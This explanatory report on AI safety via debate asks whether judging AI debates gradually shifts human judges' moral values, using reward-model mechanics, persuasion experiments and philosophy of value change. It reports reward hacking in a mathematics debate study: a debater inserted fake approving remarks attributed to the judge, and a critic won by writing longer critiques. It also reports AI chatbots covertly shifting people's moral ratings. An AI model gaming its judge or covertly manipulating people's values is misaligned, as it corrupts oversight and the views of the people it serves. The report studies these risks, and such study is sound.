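# How Judging AI Debates Could Gradually Change the Judges' Values

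## How human judges supply the reward in debate training

Debate training is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people find hard to answer themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposing sides. A person, the judge, reads the debate and picks a winner. The training algorithm turns that verdict into a reward and adjusts the debaters to make the kind of argument that won more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

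Debaters are trained on the judges' decisions, so they learn from the judges what counts as a good answer. Most research treats the judges as fixed, but reading many debates on contested moral and political questions might change their views on those questions. Value drift is a lasting change of this kind, caused by the debates themselves. If it happens, it could also change what the debaters learn.

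### From a question to a reward

In the 2018 protocol, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner based on an instruction, such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so each debater can raise its chance of winning only by lowering the other's. After training, the system gives its opening answer without a debate.

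The original case for this assumes that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the primes below some enormous number, which no judge could do by hand. Suppose one debater, Alice, states a total and also says how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then has to split that half, Bob again points to the false part, and so on. For a range of a billion, about thirty such steps leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Because Bob can expose a false total this way, Alice does best by telling the truth at the start.

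Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, makes the idea more precise. A judge limited to quick (technically, polynomial-time) computations who sees one answer with its supporting evidence can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Adding a reply from an opponent, and then an answer from the first debater, lets the same judge settle progressively harder classes of problems. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the far larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

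Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. For human judges, they rely on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and in 2018 they had little to test it on. Their one experiment used an image classifier as the AI judge. When shown six random pixels of a handwritten digit, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels.

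### Questions without an answer key

In an invented example, a developer employs 200 judges, who each read a debate and give a verdict every week. One recurring question is whether the law should allow payment to kidney donors. One debater argues that payment would lead to more transplants, so patients would live longer and better. The other argues that most sellers would be poor, and that a large sum puts pressure on people who are short of money.

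Much of this is factual, and debate may well help with that part. Each side can catch the other exaggerating the number of extra transplants or misreporting how donors fare afterwards. But even if the two sides agree on all the facts, the judge still has to decide how to weigh the welfare gained against the protection of poor people from pressure. Two judges can accept the same facts and reach opposite verdicts without either making an error that the debaters could point out.

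The prime-number debate ends in a check that gives the same result whoever performs it, whereas the kidney debate ends with the judge weighing two considerations. That verdict has no answer key, so the judges' values are the standard. If 120 of the 200 judges favour payment in March and 150 do in September, after comparable debates, nothing outside the judges can settle which figure is right.

In the first paper on the method, Irving and colleagues noted that a person could easily trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still be sceptical about using it for complex moral questions. They asked whether arguments would move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Among other remedies, they hoped judges might improve with practice, so they already allowed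 for judges changing, though only for the better.

A year later Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, called for experiments on the judges. They proposed having people play both debaters and the judge, because language models could not yet hold a serious debate. Experimenters would start with questions whose answers they knew and the judge did not, and work up towards questions of value. The later stages would be harder, they said, because debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, and without one nobody can score the result. Their intuition was that debate would act as an amplifier, correcting the biases of good judges and magnifying those of poor ones, perhaps with a threshold of ability between the two.

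The article's seven questions for social scientists cover how well untrained people judge, how to identify good judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, whether training helps, which questions suit people, what rules for debaters would make judging easier, and whether groups do better than individuals. None of them concerns whether judging changes the judges' values. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," Irving and Askell wrote, meaning that findings about people would outlast any one training method. That is a fair point about planning research, but it is much less obviously true of a particular judge over a year of debates. They could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, or roughly a thousand interactions per person.

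### Reward models, frozen and refreshed

Even at that scale, people cannot judge every debate in a training run. Irving and colleagues proposed training a reward model to predict human verdicts and using it to score most of the debates. If judging is easier than debating, the reward model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Developers can test the reward model by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

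Suppose 120 of the 200 judges would side with payment in a debate on the kidney question. A well-fitted reward model gives that side a score of 0.6, so the debater who argued for payment receives 0.6 and its opponent receives 0.4. The model has learned to predict how the judge pool, meaning all the people who supply verdicts for the training run, tends to vote, not which side is right about kidneys.

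A frozen reward model is trained only once, on the judges' early verdicts. If the developer uses verdicts from the first three months, changes in the judges by month nine can't affect the debaters' training. The drawback is that the debaters keep changing. By month nine they may be using arguments that no judge had read by month three, and the reward model has to extrapolate from the older verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that reward training in general has this problem, because human labels are expensive and developers usually collect them ahead of time, so the labels can become outdated as the system changes.

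A refreshed reward model trains repeatedly on new verdicts, say every month. This keeps it up to date with the debaters' new arguments, but any change in how the judges weigh welfare against pressure also affects the next round of rewards.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) provide a real example close to the frozen kind in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two earlier studies, then used its confidence in each side as the reward for a small language model that debated reading-comprehension questions. After debate training, the AI judge was right 4 percentage points more often. The people who gave the verdicts had finished judging before the training run began, so whatever judging had done to them could not affect the run.

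In the worst case, a modest number of bad verdicts could do a lot of damage. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat the human judge as one fixed rule, which the debaters have to work out from its verdicts. They prove that for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes when every verdict follows the rule, but on which k corrupted verdicts force mistakes in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, each corrupted label adds about one mistake in the long run. These problems were constructed for a proof, and corrupted verdicts may do less damage in real ones. The theorem also assumes there is a true rule that the corrupted verdicts depart from. A judge whose values shift has no single rule on the kidney question, so the theory as it stands doesn't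 cover value drift.

### Debate training in 2026

The published training runs now use AI judges. The most informative one for this report is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the system in training learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

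The task was competition mathematics, which has an answer key, so the researchers could see when the AI judge was wrong. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times per debate on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the remainder, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers kept the AI judge frozen throughout training. For comparison, they also trained the same model without Bob, and once more with the answer key as the reward.

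| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no opponent | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three runs without an opponent and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened to the AI judge during training. They measured how closely its verdicts matched the answer key with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for guesswork. Without an opponent, the coefficient fell steadily. Alice's rewards kept rising, while her accuracy peaked early and then fell. She had learned to insert remarks approving her work, written as if by the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the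 time. The AI judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500. With Bob as an opponent, the coefficient held steady for much longer.

The AI judge in this experiment never changed. Its verdicts became less accurate because the debaters learned where it makes mistakes. Human judges also have blind spots that debaters can find, but the judges themselves can change too. In a long training run with human judges, verdicts could shift for either reason. On a question like payment for kidneys, there would be no answer key to check the verdicts against.

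Even with debate, the critic, Bob, could still exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every time, because the AI judge favoured length. The main runs required critiques of between 50 and 150 words. The researchers think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them in some way. They also warn that value judgments may differ from mathematics, because without an objective standard an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones.

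*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a companion post by two of the researchers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, explains the choice of an AI judge. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far too many for people to judge quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write the rules of the debate and audit the results while current AI systems judge the next generation. If they are right, human values will reach training through fewer channels, namely audits and perhaps human verdicts used to tune the AI judge. They also suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it. That is a reason to keep updating a reward model, but updating it with human verdicts would let drift in the judges' values affect training.

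Studies with human judges exist, but they are short. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each participant judged a single debate, partly to keep one debate from influencing the next. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines how often judges side with a debater whose case has a built-in bias. Giving each person one debate makes sense for measuring accuracy, but it cannot reveal changes that build up over many debates.

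As of December 2026, there appears to be no published debate-training run in which people gave the verdicts over weeks or months, and no study that measured judges' moral or political views before and after such a run. Any estimate of value drift in debate judges therefore has to rely on indirect evidence from persuasion experiments, people who judge for a living, and mathematical models.

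## What value drift is and how it differs from learning

A judge who votes against payment for kidneys in March and for it in September may have read a new study, met a better debater or simply been tired on one of the two days. None of these is value drift. A change counts as value drift only if it meets four conditions:

- It lasts for weeks or more after the judge stops reading debates.
- It reaches questions that the debates did not cover.
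- The debates caused it.
- It concerns what the judge values, and not only what the judge believes about the facts.

### Values and facts

A simple model of the kidney verdict helps separate values from facts. Suppose a judge scores the welfare gained from payment as G and the pressure on poor sellers as P, and gives welfare a weight w between 0 and 1. She supports payment when w × G is larger than (1 − w) × P. If w is 0.4, G is 6 and P is 5, she compares 2.4 with 3.0 and votes against payment.

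She might change her verdict because she learns that payment would help more patients than she had thought. This raises G to 8, and 3.2 is now greater than 3.0. Or she might come to care more about welfare, which raises w to 0.5, and 3.0 is then greater than 2.5. She casts the same vote in both cases, but only the change in w is a change in her values.

This is why the definition includes questions that the debates did not cover. New facts about kidneys give a judge little reason to change their view on whether drug companies should be free to pay poor people to join risky trials. But a judge whose w has risen now puts more weight on welfare, and so will tend to shift on that question too, even without reading about drug trials. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, also treats values as principles that hold across situations.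 In its example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the land is only scrub, which is a false belief. Or the person might know that it is a forest but, under pressure they do not notice, come to rank economic needs above protecting it.

The distinction between value drift and learning is not always sharp. Whether a large sum puts "pressure" on a poor seller is partly a moral question, so P also reflects some of the judge's values. A debater could change what the judge counts as pressure without changing w. If she then applies the word differently wherever it comes up, that change counts as value drift.

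Values also tend to change more slowly than verdicts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: immediate wants, goals that are means to something else, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A judge's wish to finish her shift is an immediate want and can change within the hour. Value drift concerns the last two layers, and the research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that abstract values are fairly persistent. Most changes in verdicts therefore probably come from something other than value drift.

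### How judges would have changed anyway

People change their answers to moral questions even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in traits such as the years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over no more than two weeks, departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6% to 20% of the time. They were least consistent when several considerations conflicted, as happens in the debate about payment.

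*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports similar figures for dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Between two rounds of the survey, 6% to 17% of ratings reversed, depending on the dilemma.

If the 200 judges in the kidney example are like the people in the study by Keswani and colleagues, between 12 and 40 of them would depart from their usual answer on any given day. Many of these flips would cancel out in the total, but someone looking at a single judge could easily mistake a flip for drift.

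Events outside the debates can also shift the whole pool's views in one direction. Suppose the developer employs a second group of 200 similar people to judge debates about reading comprehension. Between March and September, the number of them who favour payment for kidneys rises from 120 to 140, perhaps because a campaign by patients has been in the news. Among those who judge the kidney debates, the number rises from 120 to 150. The best estimate is then that outside events account for 20 of the 30 extra supporters and the kidney debates for the other 10. This estimate is sound only if support would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the kidney debates, so the developer should assign people to the groups at random.

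The choice of comparison group also determines which effects count as "caused by the debates." Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Picking a winner might therefore shift a judge's views in addition to any effect of the debaters' arguments. Comparing judges with people who read the same debates but give no verdict would isolate the effect of picking a winner, while comparing them with people who see no kidney debates would measure it together with the effect of reading the debates. Both effects come from judging debates, so both count as value drift.

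No one can observe the same judge both with and without the debates, so a developer can usually only guess whether debates changed a particular judge. A developer can show with some confidence that debates changed a group of judges.

### One judge, the average and the spread

Drift in individual judges does not always show up in the pool's average. Suppose half of the 200 judges give welfare a weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, so the average is 0.5. If months of debates bring everyone to 0.5, the average does not change, even though every judge has drifted and they no longer disagree about it.

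Losing disagreement among judges can greatly change the reward. With G at 6 and P at 5, a judge votes for payment if her weight on welfare is above about 0.45. At the start, the half at 0.7 vote for payment and the half at 0.3 vote against, so a well-fitted reward model gives the debater who argues for payment a score of 0.5. Once every judge's weight is 0.5, all 200 vote for payment and the score rises to 1.0. If the two halves had moved apart, to 0.1 and 0.9, the judges would have drifted just as far, but the score would have stayed at 0.5. Anyone checking for drift therefore needs to look at individual judges and the pool's diversity as well as its average.

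Conversely, the pool can change even if no judge changes their mind. Suppose 40 of the 80 judges who oppose payment quit in frustration, and the developer does not replace them. The pool now favours payment by 120 to 40, or 75%, the same share as in September in the original example, when it was 150 out of 200. A refreshed reward model would give the debater arguing for payment 0.75 whether 30 judges had changed their minds or 40 had left.

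When dissenters leave the pool of judges, no judge's values have changed, so this is not value drift, though it could have the same effect on training. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Recruiting more opponents of payment would repair a pool that dissenters had left, but it would only hide a change in the values of the judges who stayed. High dropout is common when people have to judge repeatedly. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

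### Changes that resemble drift

Debate training is supposed to produce some lasting changes of verdict. Suppose a judge opposes paying kidney donors partly because she thinks the operation often kills them. *One size does not fit all* cites a US registry study that found 3.1 deaths per 10,000 donors within 90 days of surgery between 1994 and 2009. *Evaluating Risk in Kidney Living Donors* describes a more recent analysis of 164,593 donations that put the figure below 1 in 10,000. If a debater tells the judge this and she changes her verdict for good, she has learned a fact. If the debater instead fooled her with a false figure, the change would not be value drift either, and a correction might be enough to undo it.

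Tiredness is simple to rule out in principle, because it passes with rest. A judge who favours whichever debater is easier to follow at the end of a long shift will be back to normal after a weekend. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether tiredness explains a change. About half of the participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues considered fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been saving effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making the choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell these explanations apart from people's choices alone, and also need to ask them for their reasons.

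A judge may also grow stricter after seeing many debates. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed shifting standards among nine practitioners who graded a language model's work. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its outputs as good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen turned their criteria into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered those criteria partly by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

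Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, started by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Looking only at verdicts can miss drift, because people may keep their verdicts steady after their standards change. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without thinking the output was bad.

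The sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes and the criteria had nothing to do with morality, so the study is only indirect evidence about debate judges. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the model's outputs. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep reshaping the standard. One short session with each of nine people cannot establish that the criteria would have kept changing, but the mechanism is plausible for debate training, where the debaters keep producing new kinds of argument.

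A judge who has become stricter has undergone value drift only if her moral standard has changed. If she now wants a source for every figure, her standard of evidence has changed, but her moral views may not have. Her verdicts could still tilt towards allowing payment for organs, because transplants are easier to count than pressure on the poor. If she used to accept payment as long as most sellers were free of pressure, and now insists that all of them must be, her moral standard has changed. That change is value drift if it came from the debates, lasts and carries over to other questions.

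A debater can also win by appealing to values the judge already has. The judge may think that poor people should be free to take dangerous jobs for good pay, and the debater points out that donating a kidney is safer than many of those jobs. She changes her verdict because she sees what her own view implies, but her values haven't changed. After fifty such debates, though, she may think first of freedom of choice on any question and give it more weight than she used to. That would be drift, even though no debater told her that her values were wrong.

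In the central case of value drift, which meets all four conditions, a judge comes to give welfare more weight. She takes the autumn off from judging, but in December she is still more willing than before to accept paying people for kidneys and for joining risky drug trials. Similar people who judged debates on other subjects have not changed in this way.

### When drift is learning

She has become wiser by her new values but not by her old ones, so judging the change by its content only reopens the argument about kidneys. *The Value Change Problem* (Ammann, 2023), a series of posts, proposes looking at how a change of values came about. In one example, a man suspects that jazz is worth appreciating, goes to concerts for weeks and slowly comes to love it. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only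 the man directed the process and could have stopped it.

Debate judges fall in between. They know that both debaters are trained to persuade them, and they can quit. But their employer picks the subjects, and the training algorithm favours whatever kinds of argument win. A judge who needs the wage can't easily refuse kidney debates, even if she notices that they are affecting her.

A more exact test could be whether the judge's earlier self would endorse the change. Before the debates start, the developer could describe the views she might hold by September and ask if she would be content to hold them. This would let her veto changes that would have appalled her, but it would also block a good deal of moral improvement, because people who give up a prejudice would often have rejected their later view beforehand.

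The test is better if the earlier self has to approve only the process, not the outcome. In March the judge might agree to go wherever the arguments lead, as long as she hears both sides, can check the facts and has time to think. But she would still be consenting to something she cannot fully foresee, since nobody knows in March which persuasive techniques the debaters will have found by August.

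Her later self at least knows how the debates went. Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse, on reflection, the values they form under the influence of AI systems, and in September the judge can say whether she is glad of the change. But she will answer with her new values. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. If somebody keeps the grapes from the fox, he reports no loss, but only because he had already given up on having them. Elster points out that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever anyone did.

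A judge's views could adapt in the same way. Suppose she keeps voting to protect poor sellers, and every month she sees that most of the pool voted the other way. Eventually she stops caring about the sellers because caring doesn't change the outcome. If someone asked her in September, she would sincerely endorse her new view, although no argument had persuaded her of it.

Asking whether she wants to be someone who gives welfare this much weight may not solve the problem. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that brainwashing can shape these deeper preferences too. He takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman does not want to wash the dishes, but her upbringing has taught her to want to have only obedient desires. Her deeper preference for obedient desires is more suspect than her wish not to wash the dishes.

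Colburn's own proposal concerns covert influence, which explains a person's commitment only as long as it stays hidden from them. He borrows the case of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People leave wanting ice cream and suppose they just like the taste. If they find out about the frames, they either come up with their own reasons for wanting it or disown the craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

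For a debate judge, this suggests a way to strengthen the later self's endorsement. Someone could tell her what moved her, for instance that the debaters in favour of payment told more vivid stories about patients, and then ask whether she still holds the view and why. This requires someone to know what moved her. Colburn also presents freedom from covert influence only as a necessary condition for deciding for oneself, and leaves open whether it is enough. Two hundred honest debates about transplants might lead her to give more weight to welfare simply because she spent the year thinking about patients. Much of that change would come from the choice of subject, even though nothing was hidden from her.

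Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is a fuller account of how to change one's values well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would explain them, and revises judgments and principles until they fit together. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against each. Every judgment is open to revision, and Rawls accepted that her sense of justice might go through a "radical shift".

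To apply this, the judge might state her new view as a principle: consent and a large enough benefit to patients outweigh the pressure of poverty. She then tests it on other cases, such as whether a poor parent should be allowed to sell an eye. If she would not allow that, she has to narrow the principle or drop it. She also reads the best available case against payment. If she still gives welfare more weight than she used to after all this, there is good reason to call the change learning.

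Critics object that the same person can reach different equilibria, depending on her starting views and the order in which she hears the arguments. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. So whether a judge comes to favour or oppose payment might depend on the sequence of debates she sees, and she might still hold either view after reflecting on it.

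Defenders reply that wide reflection includes what psychologists know about such biases, so she can correct for them, perhaps by going through the arguments again in reverse order. They add that the method is meant to justify beliefs, not to guarantee a single true answer. The first reply works for biases that somebody has already identified, but it is weaker against debaters in training, which may discover new ones. Reflection of this kind also takes far more time than a judge would normally spend on a weekly verdict.

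Some versions of the method give a person's initial commitments a modest presumption in their favour. The philosopher Catherine Elgin writes that they "are not to be given up without reason". This is an attractive middle course for debate judges, because the view a judge held in March would get some extra weight but could still be overruled.

Another test is whether the judge responded to reasons. If debaters could have led her just as easily in the opposite direction, the reasons probably had little influence on her. This possibility is of some concern because in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot made people's moral ratings either stricter or more lenient, depending on the condition.

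A developer could randomly assign judges to two groups to estimate roughly how much of a shift in their views comes from the debates' content and how much from the debaters' skill. One group reads debates in which the more skilled debater argues for payment, and the other reads debates in which the more skilled debater argues against it. Suppose the first group moves 12 points towards payment and the second moves 10 points away from it. If the effects of content and skill simply add up, content accounts for half the difference between the sizes of the two shifts, or 1 point, and skill for half their sum, or 11 points. If the second group had moved only 2 points away, content would account for 5 points and skill for 7.

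Hard moral questions have good reasons on both sides, so a thoughtful person who has heard only one side should be movable in either direction, depending on which side she heard. But a judge who has heard both should not form a firm view that would have been the opposite if the other debater had been more fluent. If the reasons are balanced, she should not move far at all.

A harder objection to answer is that content can move people one way for bad reasons. Lives saved are easier to count and picture than pressure on the poor, so a bias might push judges towards welfare even when the debaters are evenly matched. A lopsided result is therefore consistent with judges responding to reasons but does not prove it, whereas an even result is a clear warning sign. The test also applies only to groups. Its advantage over both endorsement tests is that it does not rely on a judge's own account of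 why she changed. She still needs to reflect on the opposing case to show what her reasons are.

### The cost of freezing values

Because it is hard to tell learning from corruption, a developer might prefer to keep drift out of training entirely by permanently using the verdicts from March. A serious objection is that this would also preserve the moral mistakes in those verdicts. Earlier generations confidently held moral views that most people now reject, and the present generation probably holds some mistaken views too. For example, a reward model fitted to verdicts from 1800 would, in most countries, have rewarded arguments against letting women vote.

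For this reason Ammann holds that AI systems should neither prevent legitimate value changes nor cause illegitimate ones. Part of the worry is that fixed measures narrow people's attention. A school that rewards grade averages may gradually stop noticing curiosity, which the averages do not capture. A frozen reward model could likewise miss a moral consideration that none of the judges had thought of by March.

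Old verdicts also go out of date even without debates. Keswani and colleagues fitted models to each participant's answers from one session and used those models to predict the participant's later answers. For the 153 people whose choices were least stable, the predictions got clearly worse over time for three of the four sessions tested.

Freezing only a person's most basic values might do no harm in principle, because those are the values she would not want to lose. Her opinions about kidney law should change with experience, but her basic concern for suffering should not. In practice, though, few people could say which of their values are basic. For example, how someone balances welfare against protecting the poor may be a basic value rather than an opinion about policy.

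A better reply is that judges can keep changing their views while the reward model is frozen, and the developer can adopt the new views later, after testing them. A temporary freeze therefore delays moral progress in the system without ruling it out, and is much easier to defend than a permanent one.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow people's earlier moral preferences, their later ones or neither, and answer that it depends on why the preferences changed. Often nobody will know why, and then there is an argument for waiting. A developer who holds back an improvement can add it the following year, but if the developer trains on a corrupted view, the debaters will learn to argue from it and the judges will read those arguments in the next round.

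## How far AI conversations change moral and political views

Several experiments have measured how a conversation with a single AI system changes people's views. In most of them, the system argued for one side, and in some, the researchers asked for people's views again weeks or months later. These experiments are indirect evidence about judges, because the participants heard no opposing debater and didn't have to pick a winner. They do give a rough estimate of how much one conversation changes people's views and how much of that change lasts.

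### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about nine minutes with a language model told to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the position on average. With the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, they moved 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

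A month later, the researchers followed up with people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate change in views remained, and for another, 42% did. If such a conversation moved someone 10 points towards allowing payment for kidneys, about 4 points would be left after a month. These figures cover only one model and only the people who took part in the follow-up.

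Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, on ten UK policy questions. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, they asked participants their opinions again. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

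The researchers did not register this follow-up in advance, and its margin of error is wide. The remaining effect of the AI systems could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, a retention of about 3% to 26%.

The two follow-ups together suggest that opinion change fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost the same share every month, the 42% that remained after one month would fall to about 1% after five. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained, mostly after ten months, which is well above that. But the two studies used different models and different participants, so this pattern is only a guess.

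Shorter conversations also seem to have small, lasting effects. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot discussing how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later, they still felt about 0.15 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than people who had chatted about cats and dogs did.

### Facts or values?

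Some evidence suggests that much of this change came from new beliefs about the facts rather than new values. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the participant's own moral values worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

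In the most persuasive conversations, the models made about 22 checkable claims each, and roughly 30% of those claims were inaccurate. Some of the opinion change may therefore rest on false beliefs, and correcting them could undo it.

The same experiments included a procedure that resembles debate training. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far people's opinions would move. They had language models write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one the reward model scored highest. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Debate training may not have the same result, because it rewards winning a verdict rather than changing an opinion, and an opponent can point out false claims.

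### Whether AI persuasion is unusually strong

Other studies only partly test the size of these effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero. Because every comparison was with a human persuader, the analysis cannot confirm that AI moves people by 9 or 13 points compared with no persuasion. It is evidence against the idea that the AI systems of the time were much more persuasive than people.

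In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points. Newer models may explain some of the disagreement, since Hölbling and colleagues stopped their search in May 2025. The amount of text probably matters too. In seven of the 12 comparisons in Hölbling and colleagues' review, participants read one written message, so the AI couldn't benefit from writing faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI systems write as slowly and briefly as the human debaters, the advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

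A word limit on debaters, like the one Kenton and colleagues used in their mathematics experiment, might therefore weaken the debaters' influence on judges. It would not remove that influence, since AI systems held to human speed and length still shifted people's views by nearly 10 points.

### Moral ratings that moved in both directions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes.

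For four scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the participant's immorality rating without telling them. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. For the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about everyday subjects such as pets.

The average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for ratings that the chatbot tried to lower, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for ratings that it tried to raise. Two weeks later the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Forty-seven people returned for this follow-up, but only 26 contributed to the averages for ratings the chatbot tried to raise, because the others had given no rating low enough. The further change over the two weeks was too small to distinguish from chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing.

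It is hard to say how much of the two-week result is persuasion. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway because some were extreme by chance (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at neutral scenarios with high and low starting ratings. Neither group moved reliably during the session, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings of neutral scenarios fell too.

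Their main comparison at two weeks does not correct for this. For the scenarios the chatbot argued about, it counts a move towards the chatbot's side, and so usually towards the middle, as successful persuasion. For the neutral scenarios, it lets rises and falls cancel out. Teng and colleagues point out that the persuaded ratings held steady after the session while high ratings of the neutral scenarios fell, but this would also happen if the neutral ratings were later making the same move towards the middle that the persuaded ratings had already made.

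Views on punishment changed much less. They shifted modestly overall right after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later. At that point, however, people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did recommend somewhat more punishment. Punishment views may have changed less because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. But someone who has adopted a stricter moral standard would normally treat offenders differently too, so the chatbot may have changed people's answers to particular questions more than the values behind them.

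Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That may be right, but ratings of how convincing a chatbot was about pets are weak evidence either way. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds would have been a better test.

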